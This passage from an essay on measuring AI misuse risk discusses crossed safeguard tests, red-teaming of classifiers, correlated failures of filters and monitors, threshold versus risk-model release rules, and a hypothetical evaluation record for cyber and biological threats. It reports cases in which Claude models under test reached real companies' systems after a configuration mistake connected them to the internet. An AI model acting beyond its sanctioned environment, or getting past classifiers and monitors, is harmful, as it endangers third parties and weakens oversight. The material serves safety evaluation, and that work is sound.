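| Stronger model | 40% | 12% | 30% |

Testing one model with its safeguards on and off shows what effect they have on that model. Each attacker should see only one version, chosen at random, because someone who has practised without the safeguards will do better when they are on. The comparison doesn't show whether the safeguards would work as well on the next model.

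Anthropic has published an evaluation close to this design. Mythos 5 scored far higher than earlier models on hacking tasks, while Fable 5, which has classifiers, scored about the same as the older Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the classifiers withhold the extra capability from someone who asks for it openly. Measuring how much they withhold from someone trying to get past them requires red-teaming, and Anthropic concluded from such tests that breaking the classifiers was extremely difficult but not impossible.

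Running several models under the same safeguard shows how they compare when protected. In the "safeguards on" column, the success rate rises twelvefold. An evaluator who saw only that column couldn't tell whether the stronger model was twelve times as useful or the filter worked less well on it.

Only the crossed design, with all four cells, separates these explanations. Without the filter, the stronger model succeeds four times as often as the weaker one, and the filter lets through three times as large a share of the stronger model's successes. If the filter blocked the same share of both models' successes, the stronger model's success rate with the filter would be 4%, not 12%. This threefold difference is the same kind of effect as β, so the evaluator should not use a plain gap.

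Evaluators need many attempts to detect such an effect. With 200 independent attempts in each cell, the 95% interval for the factor of three would run from about 0.7 to 13, which is compatible with no effect. With 2,000 attempts, it would run from about 1.9 to 4.8.

Evaluators can also test safeguards in combination to see whether they fail independently. If independent failures would let 1% of attacks past both a filter and a monitor, but 6% get through, the two share weaknesses, and a developer who assumed independence has understated the harm sixfold.

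Testing without safeguards has its own dangers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The testers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. It then searched 481 million and found no others as serious. Evaluators who switch off safeguards need to check that the test environment is contained before the test starts.

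### The case for simple thresholds

A risk model may be more accurate than a threshold and still be worse at restraining a developer. Suppose the estimate is $80 million and the limit is $10 million. The developer can bring the estimate down to the limit by halving three of its inputs, and if each input could be wrong by a factor of three, it can defend every change. People who want to release an AI model will find the arguments for lower figures more persuasive than those for higher ones. A threshold such as "no release if the model completes more than 2% of these test attacks" leaves much less to argue about. Outsiders who have the results can check it in an afternoon, and writing it up doesn't take six months.

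The two approaches can also lead to different conclusions about the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because a model can reach a worrying level of capability while other factors keep the risk down. Under a strict threshold rule, a crossing would still have required action.

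Commentators differ on how much a company gives up by moving from thresholds to risk reports. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes how much the August report reveals, including embarrassing mistakes, but complains that it concedes objections without changing its conclusions. He prefers rules that are harder to argue away. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such reports still rely largely on what companies say about themselves, and raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still describes honesty about constraints as better than promises that a company won't keep.

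Thresholds are only as good as the reasoning behind them, and Anthropic's experience shows that they can become ambiguous just when a model approaches them. Developers can get some of the benefits of both by using a risk model to set thresholds before they test anything. With a limit of h, the formula gives the largest acceptable chance of getting past the safeguards:

p ≤ h / (N × q × D)

In the hospital example, with a limit of $20 million, a model that succeeds 2% of the time needs a filter that lets through no more than 10% of attempts. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, the filter can let through no more than 1%. If the stronger model also attracts four times as many attempts, the filter can let through no more than 0.25%. The developer can publish these three requirements in advance so that outsiders can check the arithmetic and whether the model met them.

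### An evaluation record

The record below covers a hypothetical model and two threats, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each threat has its own limit, because combining them would require weighing deaths against dollars, a judgement the evaluators have no special right to make. The limits apply to the upper end of each interval, so a developer can't pass by giving vague estimates.

| | Criminal attacks on hospital computers | Novice use of a known biological agent |
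|---|---|---|
| Capability: chance of success once the model helps | 2% (0.7–6%), from test attacks without safeguards | 1% (0.2–5%), from expert estimates and laboratory trials |
| Safeguards: chance that an attempt gets past them | 5% (3.3–7.5%), from 1,000 red-team attempts | 2% (0.7–6%), from red-teaming and a coverage check |
| Attempts a year | 1,000 (330–3,000), from crime records | 20 (7–60), from expert estimates |
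| Damage per success | $10 million ($3.3–30 million) | 1,000 deaths (100–10,000) |
| Assumed joint relation | Product of the four factors, with independent errors | The same |
| Test of that relation | Crossed test on two models found no clear interaction | None |
| Central estimate of harm a year | $10 million ($1.4–70 million) | 4 deaths (0.16–99) |
| Average over the whole range | $16 million | 15 deaths |
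| Limit on the upper end, set before testing | $100 million | 10 deaths |
| Fixed rule during use | Pause access if any one method defeats the filter on most test requests | The same |
| Not covered | Stolen weights, insiders | Stolen weights, novel agents, skilled teams |
| Decision | Within the limit | Over the limit, so no release with this capability available |

More red-teaming would do little to change the second decision. Even if the evaluators knew for certain that 2% of attempts get past the safeguards, the upper end would fall only from 99 deaths to about 82, because most of the uncertainty is about how deadly an attack would be. A filter that let through a tenth as many attempts, measured with the same relative uncertainty, would lower the upper end to 9.9 deaths, just inside the limit.
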